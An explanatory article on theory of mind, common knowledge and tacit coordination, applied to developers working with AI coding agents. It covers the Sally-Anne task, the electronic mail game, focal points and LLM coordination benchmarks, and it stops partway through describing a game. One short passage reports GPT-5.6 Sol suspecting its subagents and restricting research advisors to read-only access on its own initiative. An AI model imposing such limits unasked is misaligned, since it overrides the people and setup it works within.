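# Theory of mind and coordination between humans and AI systems

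## Minds, partners and coordination problems: the basic ideas

Theory of mind is the ability to predict and explain behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states. People use it whenever they do something together. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase, for example, each keep track of what the other can see and is about to do. Psychologists have studied this ability in apes and children since the late 1970s. Game theorists and philosophers, mostly separately, have studied how people coordinate when each person's best choice depends on what the other does. Both bodies of research now matter for artificial intelligence because people have started to share work with software that reads, writes and acts with little supervision.

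Suppose a developer asks an AI coding agent to add discount vouchers to an online shop. The agent opens the file that calculates the price of a basket and finds a function that returns the price in pounds. While the agent is writing its code, the developer changes that function to return pence, to fix recurring rounding errors in the invoices. The agent does not open the file again. Its new code subtracts 5 from a price that is now in pence, so a customer with a £5 voucher gets five pence off. The two edits are in different files, so the version-control software, which combines people's changes and flags any that overlap, merges them without a warning.

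Fixing this bug takes more guesswork, because the developer and the agent each need some idea of what the other has seen and will do next. The developer can switch her function back to pounds, or leave it and rely on the agent to convert its code to pence. The agent can convert its code, or rely on her to switch back. If both make the change, the units disagree again, and the customer now gets £500 off. If each waits for the other, the bug stays.

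### What the agent has to go on

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that engineers train on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It continues a given text one word or part of a word at a time, and further training makes the continuations useful as answers. An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's whole run as a sequence of read, edit and test commands, each paired with its result.

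Before they act, many models also write a reasoning trace, which consists of working notes in ordinary language. In the shop's case, the trace might include the line "the function returns pounds, so I can subtract the voucher directly". The trace is more text from the same model, and it may not accurately reflect the computation behind the next command.

The loop explains the voucher bug. When the developer edits the pricing file, the old version stays in the agent's text. The agent learns of her edit only if it reads the file again, runs a test that happens to expose the change, or gets a message about it.

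*SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal description of this predicament, intended to cover both people and AI agents. *S* is the true state of the project, and *B* is what a collaborator believes that state to be. If somebody else updates the project after the collaborator starts work, and the collaborator misses the update, then *B* ≠ *S*, and work that would have succeeded before the update may now fail. To recover, the collaborator has to trace the mismatch to its cause, find out what the update was, and revise *B* until it equals *S* again. A "belief" in this sense only has to be a record that guides action and can be wrong.

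Tan and colleagues analysed a collection of real coding sessions and found that users had changed the shared code in 59.0% of them. They also tested how nine models handle such changes. While an agent was working, they made small edits to the code that conflicted with the task, accompanied by a message from a simulated user. The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost less than two points each, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Small edits that did not conflict with the task made almost no difference to the seven models that received them, so the interruption itself was not the problem. In 63.3% of the examined runs that had gone from solved to unsolved, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end.

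An agent could do well on that test without thinking about the user, just by re-reading files often. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving two agents different features to add to the same software, each in its own copy of the project, so that each can learn about the other's work only through messages. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other went on as if that work did not exist. In another failure, two agents agreed carefully on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, which is the same kind of mistake as the pounds-and-pence one. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the failure rates will have changed since. But these mistakes show that the agents lacked a usable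 partner model, a representation of what the other agent knows, wants or will do.

Agents sometimes form views about their partners unprompted. *Relic* (2026) relays an incident from the AI company Prime Intellect. GPT-5.6 Sol found unexpected changes in shared code, suspected its subagents (agents working under it) of interfering, and gave research advisors read-only instructions.

### Attributing beliefs

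Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on chimpanzees. They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called this a "theory" because the individual has to infer others' mental states, which it can't observe directly, and because it can use these inferences to predict what others will do.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get at bananas that were out of reach, and after each one she chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem in which the man had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff took this to suggest that Sarah understood what the man wanted and credited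 him with knowing how to get it. They acknowledged that the experiment could not settle the matter. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would have done herself. To separate the last possibility from theory of mind, they proposed varying the actor, because an animal that merely puts itself in the actor's place should make the same choice whoever the actor is.

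A sharper test needs someone whose belief is false. The best-known version comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, who adapted a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. It runs as follows:

1. The experimenter shows a child two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child knows which is which.
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
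3. Anne takes the marble out and hides it in her box.
4. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble.
5. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is, and where it was in the beginning.

The correct answer at step 4 is the basket. A child who points to the box has reported where the marble is without accounting for Sally's belief. The questions at step 5 check that the child followed and remembers the story. Baron-Cohen and his co-authors then repeated the scene, but with the marble ending up in the experimenter's pocket, so that a child could not succeed just by avoiding one particular place. Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, averaging about four and a half years old, 23 answered the belief question correctly both times.

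Bloom and German (2000) explain why the belief has to be false. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child with no notion of belief could have answered correctly by pointing at the marble. They add that the task is also difficult because the child has to follow what two characters do, so a failure may have nothing to do with understanding minds. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control for this, which Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. This story is about as hard to follow, but the child has to reason about an outdated photograph instead of an outdated belief.

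Children around the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right on false-belief tasks, typically in the preschool years, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Researchers disagree about whether infants already understand false beliefs. Apes and monkeys appear to understand what others want and whether others know something, but it remains doubtful that they understand false beliefs.

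In the online shop, the agent is in Sally's position. It saw that the function returned pounds, and the developer changed this while the agent's attention was elsewhere. If the developer asks herself what the agent now thinks the function returns, she can predict the bug and prevent it with a one-line message.

Her failure to send that message probably involves one more layer of belief. The order of a belief is the number of minds nested in it:

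| Order | Example |
|---|---|
| Zero | The function returns pence. |
| First | The agent thinks the function returns pounds. |
| Second | The developer thinks the agent thinks the function returns pence. |
| Third | The agent thinks the developer thinks the agent thinks the function returns pounds. |

The second-order belief in the table causes the most trouble. The developer is right about the code but wrong about the agent's view of it. She assumes the agent has seen her change, so she doesn't mention it. Children pass second-order tasks at around six, about two years after they pass tasks like Sally-Anne. Adults have limits too, and Premack and Woodruff estimated that about four levels of embedding are enough to make people uncomfortable.

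### Coordination and cooperation

People use "coordination" and "cooperation" almost interchangeably in ordinary speech, and researchers' usage varies too. The distinction is useful because the two involve different difficulties. Coordination means making choices that match or fit together, while cooperation means helping someone even though it leaves the helper worse off. The difference can be shown in two small tables from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

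Before either has written any code, the developer and the agent face a coordination problem. Each has to write a part of the shop that handles money, in either pounds or pence, without seeing the other's part. Each scores 1 if both parts use the same unit and 0 if they do not. The first number in each cell is the developer's score and the second is the agent's.

| | Agent uses pounds | Agent uses pence |
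|---|---|---|
| **Developer uses pounds** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer uses pence** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An example of cooperation involves two developers, A and B, in separate companies that share a piece of software. Each can spend time writing notes on their own changes. Writing the notes lowers the writer's payoff by 1 and raises the reader's by 3.

| | B writes notes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
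| **A writes notes** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This second table is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does.

An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing only their own choice. The money table has two equilibria that involve no chance. If both use pounds, either one would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone, and the same holds if both use pence. In a third equilibrium, each tosses a coin, and the parts fit only half the time. The notes table has a single equilibrium, at the bottom right, where nobody writes anything. Both developers would prefer the top left, but from there either can go from 2 to 3 by no longer writing notes.

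Now suppose the players have some insight into each other. Let *p* be the probability the developer assigns to the agent using pence. Her expected score is *p* if she uses pence and 1 − *p* if she uses pounds, so she should use pence whenever *p* is above one half. Her best choice depends on her belief about the agent, whose choice depends in turn on what it expects of her. She may therefore need higher-order beliefs, such as a belief about what it expects her to expect. Neither has any reason to mislead the other, and a single believable message would be enough to coordinate them.

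The same calculation gives a different result for the notes table. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will write notes. A's expected score is 3*q* − 1 for writing and 3*q* for not writing. Not writing is better by 1 point whatever *q* is, so A's belief about B doesn't affect which choice is better. Even if A knew that B would write notes, A would score 3 by not writing and only 2 by writing, so the difficulty in this game is not one of prediction. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* draws the same contrast. Players who know each other to be rational can predict defection (the refusal to help) in the prisoner's dilemma, while a game with several equilibria can leave them unable to predict anything.

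In the second case, the only knowledge of minds that can still help is knowledge of motives, which can show that the table is wrong. As Effective Altruism Concepts' *game theory* points out, mutual defection is the equilibrium only if each prisoner cares about their own sentence and not about the other's. If A and B each valued the other's score as much as their own, each would count 4 when both write, 2 when one does and 0 when neither does, and writing would be the better choice whatever the other did. Repetition also changes the game, because A has to consider how B will respond next month to being let down today.

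If the agent's training has worked, a developer and her coding agent mostly face problems of coordination, since both are working toward a shop that charges the right price. Coordination is therefore the more natural starting point for thinking about the pair, though an agent that pursued something other than its user's goals would bring back the problem of conflicting goals.

### Two questions about machines

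A rule in the project's style guide, "all amounts in pence", would have prevented the voucher bug without anyone thinking about anyone's mind, as long as both parties followed it. Acting together therefore doesn't always require each party to work out what the other believes about its beliefs, though the bug can suggest that it does. It is still unclear how many orders of belief partners have to handle, when a rule or habit is enough instead, and when partners need common knowledge rather than just each knowing something. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

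Must a machine be self-aware to have that knowledge? Premack and Woodruff's definition includes attributing mental states to oneself, but their experiments, like the Sally-Anne task, dealt only with attributing them to others. Partners who model each other also have to represent themselves. "She thinks I have read the new file" is a belief about the developer, but the agent must also connect the "I" in it with its own record of what it has read.

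In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) leave open whether a machine can have the benefits of theory of mind without the emotions, motives and social risks that shaped it in humans. A paper in the volume by Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel shows that even a simple model of itself can be useful to a machine. Their agent, SAMI, introduces students on an online course to one another. In their example, a student writes that she works in Atlanta and was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as her current location. When she objects, a second layer of the program consults an explicit description of SAMI's processing steps, traces the mistake to the step that extracted places from her post, corrects the record and tells her what went wrong. SAMI thus uses a model of itself to correct its model of the student. Whether this counts as self-awareness depends on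 which sense of the word is meant, and it is a separate question whether acting together ever requires more than this.

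## Common knowledge, and why acting together can require it

Suppose the developer in the online shop does message the agent that the pricing function now returns pence. Once the agent has read the message, both of them know the unit. But the developer doesn't know that the agent has read it, so they could still make incompatible changes to their code. The agent could send a confirmation, but then it wouldn't know whether she had read it. However many confirmations they exchange, whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether the other has read it.

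Something is shared knowledge if each party knows it. It is shared to depth two if each party also knows that each party knows it, and every further depth adds another layer of the same kind. Common knowledge is shared to every depth. (Many authors write "mutual knowledge" where this terminology has "shared knowledge".)

The extra layers can change what people do even when everyone already knows the fact itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells a puzzle about a picnic where two of the diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but everybody can see at least one messy face. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other messy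 diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped at once. At the second ring both of them wipe. Both already knew that at least one face was messy, but without the announcement neither would have known that the other knew it, so neither could have learned anything from seeing the other sit still.

### Three ways to define it

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969), and Stephen Schiffer reached a definition independently in 1972. Schiffer's is the iterated definition. Write *K*(*E*) for the set of situations in which every party knows the fact *E*. Then *K*(*K*(*E*)), or *K*²(*E*), is the set in which every party knows that every party knows *E*. Common knowledge of *E* is what remains after imposing every layer at once:

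*C*(*E*) = *K*(*E*) ∩ *K*²(*E*) ∩ *K*³(*E*) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means that all the conditions hold together. They can't all be checked one by one, because the list never ends. In 1976 Robert Aumann found a test that avoids the list. It starts from the situations each party cannot tell apart. Suppose the developer sends the agent her message about the pence over an unreliable network, and the agent has no other way to find out.

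| Situation | The function returns | The message | Who confuses it with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pounds | She sends none | The agent can't tell it from 2 |
| 2 | pence | It fails to arrive | The agent can't tell it from 1, nor the developer from 3 |
| 3 | pence | It arrives | The developer can't tell it from 2 |

If the real situation is 3, the developer knows the function returns pence, because it does so in both of the situations she considers possible. The agent knows it too, from the message. Aumann's test starts at situation 3, moves to any situation that some party can't tell from the current one, and repeats. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation that can be reached this way. The developer can't tell 3 from 2, and the agent can't tell 2 from 1, so the test can reach 1, where the function returns pounds. The unit is therefore shared knowledge but not common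 knowledge. In Aumann's terms, each party's knowledge divides the situations into groups, and the situations reachable from 3 form one cell of the "meet", the finest division that never splits anyone's group.

A third definition begins with public events. Imagine that the shop uses an editor which displays every change to both parties at once, and that they both see it doing so. The display of a change is then an event that can't happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. Since everyone's knowledge comes with the event, everyone also knows that everyone knows, and a reasoner can derive as many further layers as anyone cares to ask for. The logician Jon Barwise, building on a suggestion by Gilbert Harman, put this into an equation in which common knowledge appears on both sides:

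*C* = *K*(*E* ∩ *C*)

Common knowledge of *E* is a state in which everybody knows *E* and knows that they are in that state. Written as an equation, this definition has the state on both sides, and a solution is called a fixed point. A contradiction is a trivial solution, so common knowledge is defined as the largest solution.

The encyclopedia treats the three definitions as equivalent under the standard assumptions about knowledge, which include that people always know what they do and don't know. In *Three views of common knowledge*, however, Barwise compared the iterated and fixed-point accounts with one based on the parties' shared surroundings, and claimed that no two of them are equivalent. He preferred the fixed-point account as an analysis of the everyday idea. The three accounts give the same answer for the three situations in the table.

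### The generals and the electronic mail game

The best-known argument that coordination needs common knowledge is about two generals. Their divisions will win if both attack but will be routed if only one does, and they can communicate only by messages that may not get through. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, give a short proof, using hikers instead of generals, that no number of messages makes it safe to act. Suppose seven were the smallest number that did. The general who sends the seventh message can't tell whether it arrives. For all he knows, only six have got through, and six are not enough, so he doesn't attack, which contradicts the assumption that seven were enough.

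That proof concerns guarantees, but a general might settle for good odds. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which even players who accept good odds never act. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, presents a simplified version by Stephen Morris, which is adapted here to the shop with invented odds. All the code now works in pounds. The developer maintains one half and the agent the other, and they are considering switching to pence.

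- With probability 0.4 the shop's payment company accepts amounts in pence. If both then switch, each scores 1. Anyone who switches alone scores −2.
- With probability 0.6 the company does not accept pence, and anyone who switches scores −2 whatever the other does.
- Staying with pounds always scores 0.

Only the developer sees the company's decision. If it accepts pence, her computer automatically sends the agent's computer a message. Every message that arrives triggers an automatic reply, and the network drops each message with probability 0.1. At the first dropped message the exchange stops, and each party then learns only how many messages their own computer sent. When the company does accept pence, the computers send ten messages on average, so the parties will usually have several confirmations. They still never switch. The argument goes up through the message counts:

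1. *The developer has sent none.* The company does not accept pence. Switching would cost her 2, so she stays.
2. *The agent has sent none.* Either the company does not accept pence (probability 0.6), or it does and the network dropped the first message (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04). The chance that it does not is therefore 0.6/0.64, or 0.9375. Even if the developer were certain to switch in the other case, switching would earn the agent at most 0.9375 × (−2) + 0.0625 × 1, about −1.81 on average. It stays.
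3. *The developer has sent one.* She knows that the company accepts pence, but has had no reply. Either the network dropped her message (0.1), or it delivered her message and dropped the reply (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that it dropped her message is 0.1/0.19, about 0.53. In that case the agent has sent none and, by step 2, stays. Switching earns her at most 0.53 × (−2) + 0.47 × 1, about −0.58. She stays.
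4. *The agent has sent one.* Either the network dropped its reply, which leaves the developer at one message and, by step 3, staying, or it dropped her second message. The odds are the same as in step 3, and so is the best possible average of about −0.58. The agent stays.
5. *The developer has sent two.* Either the network dropped her second message, which leaves the agent at one and staying by step 4, or it dropped the agent's second reply. She stays.

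The same reasoning applies at every later count. If someone has heard nothing back, either their last message failed or it arrived and the reply failed. The second possibility requires one more successful delivery, so the first is always more likely, and in that case the partner is one step behind and staying. A more reliable network doesn't help. With one failure in a million, the two possibilities become almost equally likely, but the best average from switching rises only to about −0.5. The walk in Aumann's test shows why switching fails, since from any point in the exchange a chain of "for all I know" leads back to the situation where the company refuses pence.

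A simple plan would serve both of them better. If the developer always switched when the company accepted pence, and the agent switched whenever it had received a message, she would average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 in those cases, and the agent would average 0.9. The plan fails because a developer who has had no reply would rather not switch. An agent that predicts this does better by not switching either, unless it has received a second message from her.

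### Settling for good odds

People can sometimes coordinate without common knowledge. The induction relies on an exchange with no fixed limit, and Rubinstein noticed that the players can rationally act if everyone knows communication will stop after a set number of messages. The simplest case is a single message with no replies, as in the table above. The developer thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the agent has received the message, so her expected payoff from switching is 0.7. An agent that receives the message knows that the company accepts pence and can expect her to switch. Both can therefore switch with shared knowledge only to depth one. Adding automatic confirmations doesn't necessarily make switching safer, because a missing confirmation then suggests that a message was lost.

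How good do the odds have to be? Let *p* be the probability, in the developer's eyes, that the company accepts pence and the agent switches. Switching earns her

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2

on average, which is better than the 0 she gets by staying when *p* is above 2/3.

In 1989, the game theorists Monderer and Samet used thresholds like this one to define a weaker version of common knowledge. A person *p*-believes something if they give it a probability of at least *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if it follows from some event that everyone *p*-believes whenever that event occurs. This is the public-event definition of common knowledge with "knows" replaced by "*p*-believes". Lederman notes that when *p* is below 1, adding layers of belief one at a time gives a different notion. If it is common *p*-belief that the company accepts pence, and *p* is at least 2/3, each party can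 switch, expecting the other to do the same.

With a single message, the relevant event is that the company accepts pence and the message arrives. Whenever this happens, the agent is certain of it and the developer gives it a probability of 0.9, so there is common 0.9-belief, well above the threshold. With endless confirmations, the highest achievable level of common belief is much lower. Any event that could serve has an earliest point at which the exchange breaks off, and one party can't tell that point from the one just before it. That party gives the event a probability of at most 0.09/0.19, about 0.47. Dozens of confirmations can therefore leave the parties with less common *p*-belief than a single unanswered message. The stakes also matter, because if a joint switch were worth 3 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 2/5 and the parties could coordinate even in the endless game.

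Monderer and Samet also showed, Lederman reports, that players can coordinate after finitely many messages if they have only common *p*-belief, for a suitable *p*, in the rules and in each other's rationality. For instance, a developer who has sent two messages knows that the agent received the first. If she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that an agent with that information will switch without working through the induction, she should switch too. Switching seems the obvious choice, and Lederman suggests that this may count against the theory. Instead of concluding that rational people can't coordinate here, one could reject the assumption that everybody is certain that everybody is rational, certain that everybody is certain of this, and so on.

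### How finite minds manage

Lederman is unpersuaded by a different objection, that nobody can hold an endless list of beliefs. He believes, for every number above zero, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly that many times. These infinitely many beliefs take him no effort because they all follow from one. Lewis had a similar solution, requiring only that people have *reason* to believe each layer, whether or not they think it through. These reasons come from a finite basis, such as an open announcement, if everyone has reason to believe the announcement took place, it gives everyone reason to believe that the others have this reason too, and everyone draws the same conclusions from it.

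People respond to whether information is private or public. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* describes an experiment by Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues in which pairs of players, as butcher and baker, could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to earn more by making hot dogs and buns together. About 15% tried to work together when they knew of the opportunity but not whether their partner did. About 50% tried when they had some layers of shared knowledge, and 85% did when a loudspeaker announced the opportunity.

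But the results of such experiments might have a simpler explanation, which is that a loudspeaker makes people feel like joining in without thinking about what anyone knows. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, therefore asked people directly what the characters in a story know. They suspected that people combine a limited ability to track layers of knowledge about what others know with a sense that some things are public.

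The 60 participants in the first study read short scenes about Edward and Sally. In one scene, a car crashes in front of the garden Edward is watering. In the public version, Sally is there talking to him. In the asymmetrical version, her roommate phones to tell her about the crash and mentions that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know about the call. In the reciprocal version, the roommate makes the same call, then goes outside and tells Edward about it. Each now knows the other knows about the crash, but Sally doesn't know that Edward has been told about the call. Participants rated their confidence that Edward was having various thoughts. One was just that the event had happened. Others contained layers of knowing, such as the two in "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash".

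When the event was public, participants' average confidence was 87.7% for the event itself, and 76.2%, 74.1% and 72.5% for thoughts with two, four and six embeddings. If they had been building each layer separately, their confidence would probably have fallen more steeply between two and six. In the other versions, they were much less willing to attribute layers to the characters that the story didn't support.

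The researchers also tested layers too deep for anyone to follow. They showed participants a thought with 18 embeddings and asked which of three commentators they agreed with. The first felt that Edward and Sally knew the fact however many layers were added, the second felt that they did not, and the third had no sense of the answer. In the public version, 63.3% chose the first commentator, compared with 23.3% in the asymmetrical version.

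The second study replaced the stories with cartoons, to check whether deep layers were hard only because the sentences were long. Two guards in a library see a student spill coffee. In the private version, bookshelves hide the guards from each other. In the reciprocal version, each secretly spots the other watching the spill, and in a doubly reciprocal version, each also discovers from security footage that the other had spotted them. In the public version, they stand in the open. Of the 57 participants, 89.5% accepted the 18-layer thought in the public version and 17.5% in the private one.

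De Freitas and colleagues describe two kinds of error. In "recursion collapse", people lose track of the layers of embedded thoughts. In "recursion extrapolation", they treat something private, or shared only to a limited depth, as common knowledge. When the guards couldn't see each other, participants still gave the embedded thoughts a confidence of 30 to 36%, where the right answer was zero. Two of the three researchers made this mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it. The samples are small, and participants judged characters rather than coordinating with anyone, so it is unclear how much people rely on such judgements when they act.

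Bolander and colleagues designed a game with penalties around the extrapolation error. Two coworkers arrive ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. The penalty is slightly larger if both go to the office than if both go to the canteen, and it can be hundreds of times larger if they split up.

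Someone who arrives at 8:50 has a colleague who arrives at either 8:40 or 9:00. A colleague who arrives at 9:00 must go to the office, so going to the office seems wise at 8:50. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both of them are early enough for coffee, but the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and choose the office for that reason, so the office seems wise at 8:40 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival time, back to 8:10. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one layer of shared knowledge that there is time for coffee, just as each delivered message adds a layer in the electronic mail game, but no arrival time makes it common knowledge. The only plan that guarantees they go to the same place is for both always to go to the office.

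Three experiments tested this on 802 people: 680 recruited online, and classes of 80 and 42 students at the Technical University of Denmark. The online players started with $10 and would have kept $9.80 by always choosing the office. They kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86% of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs made different choices, with one player going to the canteen and the other to the office. Players did not improve with practice. They were asked afterwards for a time before which they could safely have agreed to go to the canteen. Fewer than 4% answered correctly that there is none, and 89% said that for someone arriving at 8:10 it was common knowledge that both were early.

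Bolander and colleagues call this the curse of shared knowledge. They caution that the looser everyday meaning of "common knowledge" may account for some of the 89%, and that players might understand the argument but doubt that their partner does. To rule out a preference for coffee as the explanation, they ran a version with numbered cards and coloured stones for 12 students and read the rules aloud to all of them. The choices followed a similar curve, and in interviews most of the students still believed there was a safe cut-off.

 

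Players who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen about 90% of the time. With such partners, a player who arrived at 8:30 and went to the office would nearly always have sat there alone. The canteen was therefore the better choice at 8:30, but players were wrong to think it safe. There are six pairs of neighbouring arrival times, and any cut-off the players settle on will send one player in one of those pairs to the canteen and the other to the office.

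The results don't contradict the butcher-and-baker experiment, because its players were told explicitly how much their partner knew, while the canteen players had to work it out. Outside the laboratory, people more often have to work it out.

### Corals, habits and public cues

Some corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea together, using the full moon as a cue. De Freitas and colleagues mention them as a case of coordination without any reasoning about minds. If coordination just means behaviour that fits together, it does not require common knowledge.

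The corals can coordinate because evolution has tied the cue to a single response, so a coral that detects the moon spawns regardless of what its neighbours are likely to do. The induction in the electronic mail game doesn't apply to them, because it requires a party who holds back for fear that the other will hold back. It doesn't apply to a simple enough machine either. Suppose the agent's half of the shop were a script that switched to pence whenever a message arrived. A developer who had received one reply would know that the script had switched, and she would switch too. She would need to predict the script's behaviour correctly, but she wouldn't need to consider what it expected her to do.

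Habit can work in the same way between people. Lewis considered two partners who each follow a regular pattern because each thinks the other follows it mindlessly. They still coordinate, just as two drivers who both keep left for this reason avoid a crash. The encyclopedia explains that Lewis didn't define this as a convention because each partner has a false belief about the other, who is thinking just as hard.

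A public cue is enough to coordinate a group if nearly everyone detects it, if evolution, training or habit has already attached one response to it, and if nobody's response depends on doubts about the others. Common knowledge, or common *p*-belief at a high enough level, becomes important when the parties are making a new decision and each will act only if confident that the other will.

On an ordinary day, the rule "all amounts in pence" in the shop's style guide can be common knowledge between the developer and the agent, as the moon can be between two people looking at it together. If the developer decides to change the rule, the guide no longer provides that common knowledge. Until both of them have the new version, she has to consider whether the agent is still working from the old one, and whether it expects her to allow for that.

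## Choosing the same option without communicating

Sometimes the developer and the agent can't exchange any messages, even unreliable ones. If they also can't see each other's part of the shop, each has to choose pounds or pence by guessing which unit the other will use.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. Two people each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers, 100 win, and each of those is an equilibrium. The payoffs can't narrow them down. Swapping the labels 17 and 50 would leave the payoffs unchanged, so any method that considers only payoffs has to treat the two numbers alike. Two people who choose at random match once in a hundred tries on average. In practice people match much more often, because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100.

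### Focal points, levels and teams

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained such successes with focal points, which are options that stand out to all parties, so that each can expect the others to choose them. The number 1 stands out because it comes first and 100 because it comes last, though neither fact affects the payoffs.

A game called Hi-Lo shows how much this explains. Suppose the shop gains twice as much from matching in pence as from matching in pounds, because whole pence avoid rounding errors.

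| | Agent uses pounds | Agent uses pence |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer uses pounds** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer uses pence** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both using pounds is still an equilibrium, as it was when the two units were worth the same, even though pence seems the obvious choice. If the developer thinks the agent will use pence with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 2*p* from pence and 1 − *p* from pounds, so pence is better for her when *p* is above 1/3. But the agent's choice depends in turn on what it expects her to use. Even common knowledge that both are rational doesn't rule out pounds.

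Schelling's answer is that pence stands out as the better match. This correctly predicts what people do, but it doesn't explain why they are right to do it, because pence standing out gives the developer a reason to use it only if she already expects the agent to act on that. It also doesn't settle which option to choose when two stand out for different reasons. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play a version of Hi-Lo in which one lever has a slightly higher payoff than the rest and a different lever is marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

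Level-k reasoning starts from a level-0 player, who chooses on impulse or at random without thinking about the partner. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. The theory assumes that most people stop after a few steps. If level 0 chooses between pence and pounds with a coin toss, a level-1 player earns 1 on average from pence and ½ from pounds, so level 1 and every level above it choose pence. But if level 0 chooses pounds out of habit more than two-thirds of the time, level 1 does better with pounds, and every higher level chooses pounds too. Two careful players could then settle on pounds while knowing that pence would be better for both. They would also misjudge each other, because each assumes the partner reasons one level lower.

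The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in such games ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A team reasoner finds the combination of choices that is best for the pair and does their own part in it. In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both to use pence, and neither has to predict the other to find it. But both have to reason this way, so the developer still needs a modest belief about the agent. If an agent that isn't a team reasoner would use pounds, she does better with pence only if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the agent is a team reasoner.

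Team reasoning can't settle which option to choose when the best combinations are equally good, as when two partners do equally well by both using pounds or both using pence. But partners can also apply it to rules for choosing. If both toss a coin, they match half the time, and if both follow the rule "use the unit that most payment software uses", they nearly always match, so a team would prefer the second rule. Team reasoning then relies on a focal point, but it also gives the partners a reason to act on it, which the focal point alone does not.

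In 2010 Nicholas Bardsley, Sugden and two colleagues tested which of these approaches people use by giving lists of options to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham under three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner would choose, or try to match a partner. Aharon and colleagues measure agreement in their results by multiplying the chance that two randomly drawn participants gave the same answer by the number of options. Random answers score about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

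| People's average agreement | Pick | Guess | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

If level-k is right, people trying to match a partner should give much the same answers as people guessing what a partner picked, since both are responding to what they imagine the partner would choose on impulse. The Nottingham scores roughly fit that prediction. In Amsterdam, agreement rose sharply only when people tried to match, which suggests that they looked for a rule both partners could follow. Bardsley and his co-authors likewise concluded that the Amsterdam experiment favoured team reasoning and the Nottingham experiment favoured a close relative of level-k, so people may reason in either way depending on the situation.

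### Cat and Dog

In Hi-Lo, players who make a mistake only lose the prize. Hayler and colleagues' main test, a game called Cat and Dog, adds a heavy penalty for mismatches and a way to avoid them. Two players, Alice and Bob, share a score. A wall separates them, and Alice's side contains either a cat or a dog, with equal probability.

1. Alice makes one move. She can end the game for 1 point, remove the wall at a cost of 5, turn on a light on Bob's side for free, or leave the light off for free.
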